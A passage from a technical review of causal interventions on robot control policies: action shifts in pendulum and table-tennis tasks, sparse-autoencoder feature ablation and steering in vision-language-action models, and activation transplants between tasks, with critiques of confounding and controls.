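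They tested the theory on ten artificial models that did meet the conditions. Each had nine causes, all of which received shifts, and one target. The loss fell almost to 0, and both maps converged to the known solution. These tests used 10 million sets of shifts per model, with 1,024 samples for each set, and large neural networks in place of the Gaussian kernels. The results confirm that the training procedure can find the right answer when there is one, but they do not confirm that the kernel maps are accurate when only a policy's actions receive shifts.

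### Two pendulum policies

In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, a standard test environment, a pendulum starts at a random angle and a weak motor has to swing it upright and keep it there. The reward at each step is

−(θ² + 0.1 × angular velocity² + 0.001 × torque²),

where θ is the angle from upright, and positive angles and torques are counterclockwise. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and used the total reward of the remaining 125 as the target. For each policy they ran 100 rollouts under each of 100,000 sets of shifts. That comes to 2 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the policy was trained on.

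The state map for Policy A gave high values to pendulums that started at the lower right and swung clockwise, and low values to those that started at the lower left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetric and all starting angles are equally likely, so the difference must come from the policy. Kekić and colleagues confirmed the difference by comparing starting positions directly. The average reward was −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. Because the environment chooses the starting angle at random, this difference is a causal effect of the starting side.

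The comparison didn't separate rollouts by direction of swing, so that part of the finding has weaker support. The researchers plotted the ten test rollouts with the highest predicted rewards and the ten with the lowest. These showed the expected directions, but the predictions came from the same map. Grouping ordinary rollouts by starting angle could also have revealed the difference between the sides, but the map was useful because it suggested which groups to compare. The linear version of the method missed the pattern.

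For Policy B, the shift map was the informative one. More negative torque improved the return, particularly towards the end of the map, which is a sign of asymmetry. If a policy treats left and right alike, a positive shift must have the same average effect as an equal negative one, because every rollout has an equally likely mirror image.

The pendulum's recorded movements showed that the cause was policy B's failure to hold the pendulum upright reliably. The policy let the pendulum tip over counterclockwise and then applied positive torque to bring it round in a full turn. Kekić and colleagues conclude that more negative torque at the top would prevent the fall. The random shifts support the claim that more negative torque helps on average, and the linear version gave the same result. But the shift map doesn't depend on the pendulum's position, so the advice to apply the torque at the top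 comes from looking at the trajectories. A direct test would add a small negative torque whenever the pendulum was near the top and measure the return in new rollouts.

The shifts were also fairly large. For both policies, one torque axis in the heat maps runs from −7.65 to 7.51, which is presumably the range of the shifts. With 7.5 million normally distributed shifts, this range implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. Gymnasium limits the torque to 2 in either direction, so when the policy already applies a torque of 2, a positive shift can't increase it. The maps therefore average over many cases in which the limit reduced or cancelled the shift.

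### Table tennis and 400 missed balls

The other policy controlled a simulated robot arm with four joints and eight air-powered muscles. A ball gun launched balls, and the arm had to return them to a target on the far side of the table. The reward came only at the end. A returned ball earned a higher reward the closer it landed to the target, and a miss brought a larger penalty the further the racket had been from the ball.

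Kekić and colleagues drew several conclusions from the state map:

- Balls towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return.
- So were balls that bounced closer to the net.
- The arm did better with the racket relatively high and far out than with it low and close to the base.
- Swinging back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it led to high rewards, while swinging forward too early led to low ones.

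They compared the map with the positions of 400 missed balls relative to the racket. More balls passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner side. This agrees with the findings about the outer edge and the racket's position, and indirectly with the finding about the net.

The comparison would be stronger if it included the balls that the robot hit. If 70% of all balls arrive on the outer side, about 70% of the misses will be there too, even for a robot that is equally good on both sides. The share of balls missed on each side would show whether the robot is worse on one of them.

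The conclusion about the timing of the swing is based only on the heat map, and the ball may be a confounder. An awkward ball might both make the arm swing early and be hard to return, so early swings would coincide with low rewards without causing them. The random shifts don't rule this out, because the state map uses the arm's actual position, which depends on both the ball and the shifts. To test this, an experimenter could launch the same ball repeatedly, delay the swing in half of the rollouts, and compare the rewards. The findings about the ball's path are less vulnerable to confounding because the arm can't affect the ball before touching it.

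The way the researchers padded the data raises another doubt. The method needs rollouts of equal length, but a rollout ends when the racket hits the ball, usually between steps 90 and 100, or after about 125 to 135 steps if it misses. The researchers filled the remaining steps, up to 150, with zeros. A row of zeros at step 110 therefore almost always means that the robot hit the ball, and the state map can predict a high reward from it. The swing mostly comes before this point, but the colours from about step 90 onwards may partly reflect the zeros. Refitting the maps on only the first 90 steps would show which patterns remain.

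## Switching off single features in robot vision-language-action models

Kekić and colleagues disturb a policy from outside by adding random amounts to its actions. An experimenter can also change a single latent inside the network while the robot is moving. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in two large robot policies, removing one latent at a time and counting how many tasks the robot still completed. The change in success rate is the average effect of removing that latent.

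The hidden state of a large network has thousands of coordinates, none with an obvious meaning, unlike a skill embedding, which has a few coordinates and enters the policy as a separate input. Experimenters studying a hidden state must therefore first decide what counts as a latent and then choose a few candidates to test.

### Vision-language-action models and LIBERO

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and puts out robot movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Jin and colleagues studied two:

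- OpenVLA is a single network with seven billion parameters. It writes each action as seven tokens in a row, and each token picks one of 256 values for one part of the movement.
- π0.5 has two parts. A vision-language backbone called PaliGemma processes the images and the instruction. A smaller network, the action expert, reads the backbone's intermediate results and refines random noise, step by step, into a sequence of continuous movements.

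LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, with four suites of ten tasks each. Three suites (Spatial, Object and Goal) have short tasks, and the fourth, LIBERO-10, has longer ones, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. Without any edits, OpenVLA completed 68.0% of rollouts and π0.5 about 97%.

High scores on LIBERO don't show that a policy has general skills. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) cites tests in which moving the objects slightly reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 0% and π0.5's to at most 38%. A feature that matters on LIBERO could therefore be part of a memorised movement.

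### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, the network's hidden state h is a list of between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers. Networks seem to represent more quantities than they have coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them by rewriting h as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and zᵢ is its activation, which an encoder computes from h. Training the autoencoder makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping almost every zᵢ at 0, and it uses no labels for what the features should mean. Jin and colleagues allow 64 active features per hidden state on average, out of 32,768 in OpenVLA, 2,048 in π0.5's backbone and 1,024 in its action expert.

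Sparsity favors some axes over others, because rotating the features would usually make more of them active at once, but it doesn't completely determine the axes. When Jin and colleagues retrained their autoencoders from different random seeds and matched the features by direction, any two runs shared at most two of their five top-ranked features. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, found more agreement in OpenVLA, where two runs shared 81% to 83% of the named features. A label such as "feature 948" thus refers to a direction in one autoencoder, and an analyst who trains another may not find the same direction.

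### Ranking features by events in the robot's motion

Testing every feature in closed loop would take far too many rollouts. Jin and colleagues therefore look for features whose activity changes at important moments, which they identify from the robot's motion alone:

- An algorithm picks the fewest points along the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. These points, about four to seven per rollout, are the keyframes. They tend to fall where the arm changes direction.
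- A clustering step groups the keyframes of each task by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. A group counts as an event if it occurs in at least half of the task's rollouts.
- For each feature, the algorithm compares the activation within five steps of a keyframe with three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down.

The score for one keyframe at time t is

max(0, Σ q(δ) z(t + δ)),

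where δ runs from −5 to 5 and q is the shape, shifted to average 0 and scaled to length 1. A feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the keyframe scores 1.65 on the step-up shape, while one that stays at 10 throughout scores 0. The algorithm averages these scores within each rollout and event, keeps the best-fitting shape, and then averages over rollouts and events.

The researchers compared this event-aligned ranking with two simpler ones, which ranked features by their average activation near keyframes (window-mean) or over whole rollouts (task-mean). For a fourth group, they randomly chose features that were active at least once and that none of the rankings had selected.

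### Removing one feature and keeping the rest

To edit a feature, Jin and colleagues multiply its activation by a factor α and add the resulting change to the original hidden state:

h′ = h + (α − 1) zᵢ dᵢ.

Setting α to 0 removes the feature's contribution, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it above 1 increases the contribution. For example, if h = (5, 3), zᵢ = 4 and dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), the feature contributes zᵢdᵢ = (2.4, 3.2). Setting α to 0 subtracts this contribution and gives (2.6, −0.2). Setting α to 1.5 adds half of it and gives (6.2, 4.6).

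The formula starts from h rather than the reconstruction ĥ, so the edit preserves whatever the autoencoder did not capture. It also keeps the latent's link to the scene, as a shift in the torque does. Because the experimenter chooses α, the comparison with unedited rollouts is unconfounded.

### Success rates after removal

The researchers removed the top five features of each ranking in OpenVLA and the top three in π0.5, one at a time, for whole rollouts. The table gives average success rates over the four suites. For π0.5, each range covers four layers.

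| Where the feature is | No edit | Event-aligned | Window-mean | Task-mean | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.7–96.7% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

Switching off an event-aligned feature in OpenVLA lowered performance by 19.2 points on average, while switching off a random one did not lower it. Three of the five event-aligned features caused nearly all of the loss, at roughly 32 points each. In π0.5's backbone, switching off the features chosen by any ranking lowered performance by at most 2.8 points on average. Each backbone average comes from 600 rollouts and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so most of the differences are within the noise. In π0.5's action expert, switching off ranked features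 lowered performance by 81 to 96 points, compared with 0.7 to 23.4 for random ones.

The random features show that removing just any feature isn't enough to cause these losses, but they are an imperfect control. The size of an edit is proportional to the feature's activation, and a random feature may rarely be active, in which case removing it changes very little. In OpenVLA, edit size can't fully explain the event-aligned result, because the window-mean and task-mean features are the most active of all and removing them causes a loss of only about 4 points. In the action expert, removing the most active features also does the most damage, so edit size could explain much of the gap.

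The averages for random features also hide large differences between features. At layer 11 of the action expert, switching off the three random selections changed the success rate by −24.9, −0.4 and +1.1 points. Each figure averages four suites, with a separately chosen feature in each, so we would expect a loss of about 24 points if one feature reduced success to almost zero in its suite and the other three had no effect. At layer 5, all three selections lowered the success rate by between 21 and 25 points. Only about 150 features are ever active in that layer, and 64 are active at a time, so a random choice there is likely to pick a feature that is often active.

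The large effects replicate. On LIBERO-Goal, Jin and colleagues repeated the action-expert test at layer 17 with new starting positions and two more autoencoders, choosing the top features anew for each. Average losses ranged from 67.0 to 88.7 points, compared with 69.4 originally. Every autoencoder therefore contained features whose removal caused large losses, though they were not generally the same features.

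### A small effect may reflect redundancy

Removing a backbone feature might make no difference because the policy doesn't use it, or because other features carry the same information.

Jin and colleagues tested this by removing 16 random active features at once. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Backbone layer | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
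| 0 | −31.3 | −45.5 | −89.8 | −15.5 |
| 5 | −11.3 | −10.1 | −18.5 | −8.8 |
| 11 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −1.1 | −12.8 |
| 16 | +2.2 | +1.2 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

At layer 0, removing 16 features together caused an average loss of 45.5 points. Removing a single random feature caused a loss of 0.7 points, so 16 independent losses would have added up to about 11. The joint loss is four times that, as expected if the features are redundant. But a policy that tolerates small disturbances and fails beyond some threshold would show the same pattern, even if no two features carried the same information. Pushing the hidden state equally far in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the single removals at layer 0 badly understate how much the policy depends on its features together.

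The lack of any effect at layer 16 has a different explanation. The action expert reads from every layer of the backbone, and an edit made after one layer can reach it only through later layers. Only one layer remains after layer 16, so the policy may have used the information before the edit.

### A large effect may reflect general damage

Removing a feature can push the hidden state outside the range that the rest of the network was trained on, and then almost any task would fail. A drop in success rate from 96% to 0% is therefore not proof that the feature is essential to a particular skill.

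One check is whether the damage is specific to the task. For each of 30 events in LIBERO-10, Jin and colleagues suppressed the highest-scoring feature both in the task that contained the event and in a different task. In OpenVLA, removing the feature completely lowered performance by 17.8 points on the target task and 17.3 on the other. In the action expert, where they scaled the features to 0.7 to avoid a total collapse, the losses were 24.0 and 26.9 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that many of these features take part in movements that all the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping. This is plausible, but general damage would also cause similar losses on both tasks. Testing on tasks that share only some movements would help distinguish the two explanations. Suppressing a grasping feature, for instance, should do less harm when the robot only has to push something.

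The researchers also compared SAE features with directions found without an SAE. For each task, they scaled the top event-aligned feature in layer 17 of the action expert to 0.6 and measured how far this moved the hidden state at every step. They then moved the hidden state equally far along the other directions.

| Direction of the edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No edit | 99.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% |
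| Principal component (a direction of high variance) | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate of the hidden state | 83.0% |
| Independent component | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |
| Average difference between event and non-event states | 90.5% |

Editing the SAE feature did the most harm, though its 95% interval (74.0% to 80.0%) includes the result for the principal component. Editing a random direction caused a 10-point loss, compared with 22 points for the SAE feature. This comparison slightly overstates the general damage from moving the hidden state, because the researchers used the event ranking to pick each "random" direction from a set of 64. Part of the loss therefore comes from moving the hidden state at all, and part depends on the direction. In OpenVLA, none of the equally sized edits had a detectable effect, including the one to the SAE feature, so there is no comparison of this kind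 for the complete removals that caused a 19.2-point loss.

In one recorded OpenVLA failure, the robot with the feature switched off misjudged where the target was, then failed to grasp and place it. In a recorded π0.5 failure, the arm became unstable and ran out of time after 220 steps, although the unedited policy had finished in 97. This instability looks more like general damage than the loss of a particular skill.

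The measured effect also depends on how long the feature is removed. In 12 tasks, the researchers removed one feature at layer 17 of the action expert, always from starting positions where the unedited policy succeeded. When they removed it for the whole rollout, the average success rate was 16.7%, because ten tasks failed every time and two were unaffected. When they removed it only for the 30 steps before the expected end, the success rate was 71.1%, compared with 91.7% when they removed a random feature over the same steps. During a long removal, errors can accumulate and move the robot into unfamiliar positions, so the measured effect includes the policy's inability to recover.

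### Accurate reconstruction without working behaviour

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how much of the variance in the hidden states it explains. Jin and colleagues also replaced the hidden state h with its reconstruction ĥ during rollouts, without removing any feature, and tested whether the robot could still do its tasks.

| Layer | Variance explained | Success with h | Success with ĥ |
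|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5, backbone (four layers) | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5, action expert (four layers) | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the autoencoder missed only 0.1% of the variance, but the policy never succeeded. The variance measure weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it, while a policy may depend on directions along which they hardly vary. OpenVLA also chooses each part of an action from 256 fixed values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one. The failed rollouts typically ended with the robot almost motionless. The scene then stopped changing, so the policy kept receiving the same image and stayed stuck.

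Grant and colleagues mainly transplant activations from one task to another, but they also found a similar failure in π0.5. When they averaged the hidden states over the 50 action tokens before training the autoencoder, it explained more than 95% of the variance. But replacing the hidden states with the autoencoder's output cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing.

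These failures are the reason for adding only the change in the reconstruction to h, and they also limit what the single-feature tests can show. At OpenVLA's layer 31, the reconstruction preserves only half of the original success rate, so the dictionary misses something important to the policy that no ranking of SAE features can find.

### Changing the dose

Removal compares only two amounts of a feature, none and the usual amount. Varying α between 0 and 1 gives a dose-response curve, which shows how behaviour changes with the strength of the edit. In the action expert on LIBERO-10, success rose with α from collapse at 0 to normal at 1 at every layer Jin and colleagues tested, but most of the rise took place within a narrow range of α. An analyst who tried only 0 and 1 would miss this, and one who tried a single value just above the steep part might conclude that the feature had no effect.

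An edit can also change how the robot does a task without changing its success rate. On two bowl-lifting tasks, the researchers scaled six features of the action expert at layer 5, with α between 0 and 2, and measured how high the robot lifted the bowl. At α = 1.5, scaling feature 948 raised the bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual on a LIBERO-Goal task, and scaling feature 846 raised it 7.2 cm higher on a LIBERO-Spatial task. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials of the first edit and all 20 of the second, so success rate alone would not have shown either effect.

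Feature 948 came from the random group, so the event ranking had missed a feature with a large effect on lifting. The researchers also highlighted these two after seeing the results for all six features on each task, and the best of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A follow-up used new autoencoders, features chosen in advance by the event ranking, and 30 new starting positions per task. The table shows the results for feature 21 when the task was to put a bowl on a stove.

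| α | Change in the bowl's maximum height | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The increase at α = 1.5 is much smaller than 6.1 cm, but its 95% interval (0.4 to 1.5 cm) excludes 0. The bowl also went 2.2 cm higher than when the researchers amplified a random feature by the same factor. When they amplified a feature chosen on a task with a milk carton, the carton went higher than with no edit, but no higher than when they amplified a random feature. Without the comparison to random features, both results would have seemed to support the ranking.

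Feature 21 can adjust a lift that is already under way, but there is no evidence that it can start one. When the researchers gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that involved no handling of objects, amplifying the feature did not make the robot lift the bowl higher than it did without the edit. The unedited policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts under this instruction, which shows how much it relies on the scene.

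Smaller changes in motion are also common. When OpenVLA succeeded both with and without the edit, removing an event-aligned feature shifted the gripper's path by an average of 4.5 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for a random feature. The researchers also asked a real robot arm running π0.5 for red or yellow chips while suppressing selected features. Stronger suppression at layer 17 left the gripper farther from the requested chips, while results at earlier layers were noisier. They kept the edits mild because a badly chosen α could have made the arm lurch.

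They also tried an older method on the same robot, from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). It translates directions inside the network into words and amplifies those whose words match the desired behaviour. The results of amplifying six directions associated with "red" or "yellow" overlapped with those of amplifying six random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

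### Features named from video

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, started from the features instead of the motion. They plotted each feature's activation alongside the rollout video and looked for an event that explained it. They could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features. Most of these features were specific to a few episodes or scenes. A classifier trained on 30 hand-labelled examples classified only 32 of 2,044 features in one layer of π0.5's backbone as general, and 8 of 1,775 in a layer of OpenVLA.

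They then tested two of the general features, each on three tasks. Feature 128 was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When they strengthened it, the robot went to the object and hovered there without picking it up. Feature 1902 was active while the robot carried an object to its destination. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

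The robot would fail the task in both cases, so the success rate alone could not distinguish these edits from general damage. How the robot fails is much better evidence, because there is no particular reason to expect a damaged policy to hover over the right object.

These results come from layer 5 of the backbone, where Jin and colleagues found almost no effect from removing a feature. The two findings are compatible because the interventions differ. Swann and colleagues add a fixed amount of the feature's direction to every token, whether or not the feature is active:

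h′ = h + α dᵢ.

A large enough push on a feature can change behaviour even if the policy doesn't depend on that feature. Removing the feature tests whether the policy depends on it, and it may not if other features carry the same information. The autoencoders also differ, because Swann and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all tokens before training theirs.

Swann and colleagues report that many features with a clear interpretation had little or unpredictable influence when used for steering. They suggest that later parts of the network may transform the edit in complicated ways, or that the features may predict behaviour without causing it.

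### Features that accompany success

A feature that activates whenever a can drops into the basket will be active in every successful rollout, so it will be perfectly associated with success. But removing it might have no effect on success, because the task is already complete by the time it activates.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for associations between features and task success in 500 OpenVLA rollouts on LIBERO-10. For each feature, they took the 30 rollouts where it activated most strongly and counted the successes. For feature 1578, 28 of the 30 rollouts succeeded, compared with one of the 30 for feature 480.

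The task is a confounder here, as it was for skill embeddings. Three of the four features with the strongest link to failure had all of their top rollouts in a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, where OpenVLA failed 88% of the time. Any feature specific to that task would have about 26 failures in its top 30, and these three had 29. Feature 480 is more interesting because its top rollouts came from four tasks, but it was most active when the robot had stalled near an object, so it may well reflect a failure that has already begun. Rogers and colleagues did not edit any features, and they describe the features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

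Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, went on to change the policy. They studied "state hallucination", in which a robot acts as if something had happened that hasn't. For example, it might close its gripper on empty air, then move to the destination and open the gripper there. They scored each feature by its average peak activation in failures with hallucination, minus the mean of two other averages, one for successes without hallucination and one for failures without it. They called the highest-scoring features "hallucination features" and used a matching score to pick out "success features".

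They then retrained OpenVLA and π0.5 to reduce the top five hallucination features and increase the top five success features. Averaged over two simulated benchmarks, the share of rollouts with a hallucination fell from 55.0% to 33.5%, and success without hallucination rose from 27.5% to 52.2%. On a real robot, success without hallucination rose by 20 points.

The retraining clearly helped, but it doesn't show that the ten features caused the original failures, because training alters weights throughout the network and any of those changes could have caused the improvement. The choice of features made some difference. When Lee and colleagues selected them from activations averaged over the whole image, instead of separately for regions such as the gripper and the target object, success without hallucination reached only 38.3%. That is still well above 27.5%, so a comparison with retraining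 on ten random features would be useful. Removing the hallucination features from the original policy, one at a time, would test their effects more directly.

Ahmed and colleagues test association and effect separately. They name a feature after a fact, such as "the arm moves down next", only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, including in rollouts not used to choose the name. To test the effect, they hold the feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation while the robot runs. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features and random directions never raised it by more than 8 percentage points.

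In π0.5, the same test gave the opposite result. One feature was reliably active when the arm was about to move in the positive x direction. Holding it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas holding random features high gave 48%. The feature did control movement along the x axis, but an engineer who relied on its name to steer the arm would have got the opposite of the intended effect.

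## Moving activations from one robot task into another

In LIBERO's training demonstrations, each object usually appears in the same place. A latent that becomes active whenever the robot fetches the wine bottle is therefore also active whenever the arm moves toward the bottle's usual spot, so it could represent either the bottle or the location. Removing the latent in the familiar scene can't show which it represents, because the robot would fail to fetch the bottle in either case.

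In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant and colleagues try to separate the two readings by moving activations between tasks. They record a policy's activations during task A, write them into the same policy while it faces the scene of task B, and observe where the arm goes. They also switch off single SAE features, which had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the cases they tried, depending on the policy.

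### How the transplant works

The method extends activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe this as overwriting some of a network's activations during one run with activations saved from another, then observing the change in output. Grant and colleagues do it throughout a rollout:

- In the source run, the policy does task A normally, and the experimenter saves the hidden state h of the chosen layers every time the robot calls the network.
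- In the destination run, the policy faces scene B, usually with B's instruction. At call t, the state saved at call t of the source run replaces the live one.
- The rest of the network computes an action from the replaced state, and the robot carries it out. The next call uses the next saved state, whatever the cameras now show.

In π0.5, the main transplant replaces activations in layers 16 and 17 of the action expert, the last two of its 18 layers. When Jin and colleagues scaled a feature, its activation still depended on the scene. A transplant removes that dependence, as do(z = a) does, but it uses a sequence of recorded states instead of a single value.

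### Measuring which task the arm follows

To score a run, Grant and colleagues compare its actions with those of two unedited runs, one of each task:

Δ = cos(action, action in A) − cos(action, action in B).

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A positive Δ therefore means that the arm is moving more like it did in the source task. The override rate is the share of Δ values that are positive, after excluding those within 0.05 of 0. For example, cosines of 0.71 and 0.31 would count for the source, while 0.90 and 0.88 would be excluded.

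Excluding some steps as near ties is reasonable, because two tasks can begin with the same movement. But the exclusion removes 0.3% of steps for π0.5 and about 60% for X-VLA, a smaller policy. The table also gives the rates with near ties included and, for two policies, the rates based on the gripper's velocity instead of the action. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions, and GR00T N1.5 is a policy for humanoid robots.

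| Policy | Episodes | Success on task B | Override, near ties excluded | Near ties included | Near ties included, by velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |

Including near ties doesn't change the rate for π0.5. It doesn't change SmolVLA's rate either, because the researchers excluded none of its episodes. X-VLA has the highest rate in the table when near ties are excluded, but most of its movement resembled both tasks about equally. GR00T's rate drops from 57.0% to 6.7% when the measure changes, so it is hard to say that its arm followed the source task at all.

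A run that resembles neither task will fall on each side about equally often, so an override rate of 50% doesn't show that the transplant partly worked. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's recorded activity with random vectors of the same size, the rate was 45.5% over 200 episodes. The averages for SmolVLA and GR00T are close to this, but they combine very different results. SmolVLA's rate was 78.6% when the transplant went into its action expert and 25.6% when it went into its vision-language model. In the first case the arm reached for the wrong place, while in the second it tended to stall. GR00T's rate was 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal and 33.3% on long tasks.

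SmolVLA also received a weaker intervention. Its code bypasses the point where the researchers edited the other policies, so they overwrote only part of each layer's contribution and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. This may explain some of the gap between 52.1% and 99.6%. A sixth policy, ACT, had an override rate of 0%, but the edit left its actions bit-for-bit identical, so the 0% rate isn't evidence of resistance.

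The step-by-step comparison can also overstate how closely the arm follows a path. When the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded states, π0.5's override rate fell only from 100% to 87.0%, so the measure must largely reflect the general direction of movement. They therefore also compared the shapes of whole paths using dynamic time warping, which allows for differences in speed. By this measure, the transplanted run was closer to the source in 90.7% of 270 episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% of 44 on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-10 the figure was only 45.8% of 24, which the researchers attribute to transplanted runs ending early.

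### Why the success rate gives the wrong answer

π0.5 normally succeeds about 90% of the time, and the transplant reduces its success on task B to 2.6%. Random vectors of the same size also reduced success, to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object. The drop in success alone therefore shows only that the policy can't work with the inserted activity, not that the overwritten layers hold a latent for the task or for the skill it requires.

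The arm's paths are more informative. The arm went to where the source task's objects had been, and any objects it moved belonged to scene B. This suggests that the activations encode a location rather than an object's identity.

### A physical arm and a moved object

Grant and colleagues then trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The model succeeded in 160 of 210 ordinary trials. They moved activations in both directions between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a gray block on a blue one. The table shows how often the arm did the source task instead of the one it was instructed to do.

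| Activity written into the last two layers | Source: blocks; instruction: toy | Source: toy; instruction: blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the source task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The eight failures in the second column came after the arm had reached for the toy and failed to grip its soft body.

Next, the researchers moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. The arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials, 25 in each direction. If nothing was there, it closed on empty air. When two blocks had changed places, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. When given the source task's instruction without a transplant, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

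### How much of the result is built in

The last two layers are an unusual place for a transplant, because almost nothing comes after them. π0.5 produces an action by starting from random noise, ε, and repeatedly adding small changes that the action expert computes. In the source run these changes add up to a_A − ε_A, where a_A is the final action. Overwriting the last layers makes the expert compute the same changes again, whatever the cameras show. With new noise ε_B, the result is

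action = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A).

Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the source action recurs exactly if the noise is also the same. Two draws of fresh noise gave errors of 2.18 and 3.73, both larger than the action, which had a size of 1.03. The researchers therefore reused the recorded noise on the physical arm, but not in the main simulations, where the errors presumably averaged out over many calls.

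In the moved-object test, the arm was replaying its earlier commands. Sending it those commands without the network would also have taken it to the old position all 50 times. The test confirms that the activity in the last layers encodes a movement towards a place, but it doesn't show how π0.5 chooses the place. The unedited policy followed the object, so it was evidently using its cameras to choose.

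Even "location" may be too strong a description. In simulation, each of π0.5's actions is a change in the gripper's position, not a destination. If the arm started 10 cm further left, the recorded commands would take it 10 cm left of the original endpoint, whereas a policy acting on a stored location would correct for the difference. Grant and colleagues propose a related test, moving the entire scene to distinguish absolute coordinates from positions relative to the scene, but they did not run it.

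The same reasoning explains why the amount of training data made no difference. Policies trained on 168, 512 and 1,693 demonstrations all followed the source in 54 of 54 episodes, as expected if the edit determines the output.

The outcome of a partial transplant is less predetermined because some of the live activity remains. Grant and colleagues mixed the live activity with the recorded state, giving the recorded state a weight of α.

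| α | Episodes that followed the source | Successes on task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

They interpret this as a bias that grows with α, but simply averaging two commands would produce much the same result. The mixing happens at both layers, so if layer 17 responded roughly linearly, the live activity would make up (1 − α)² of the output. The recorded activity would then make up 44% at α = 0.25 and 75% at α = 0.5, where the arm changes sides.

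### Edits that leave the policy able to see

Edits that let the cameras still influence the action give better evidence about objects and locations. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) took π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and averaged its hidden states at the positions of the instruction's words over 20 demonstrations of a task. Adding this average to a run with a blank instruction raised the success rate from 16–28% to 81–94%, so the average captures most of what the instruction contributes.

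Li then put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. When Li gave the network the word embeddings and averaged states for fetching the wine bottle, the arm picked up the orange juice. Four tests of this kind had an average success rate of 85%. The network still received live images, so it could have steered the arm towards the bottle. These tests therefore support the location reading for π0 much more strongly than replaying its last layers could.

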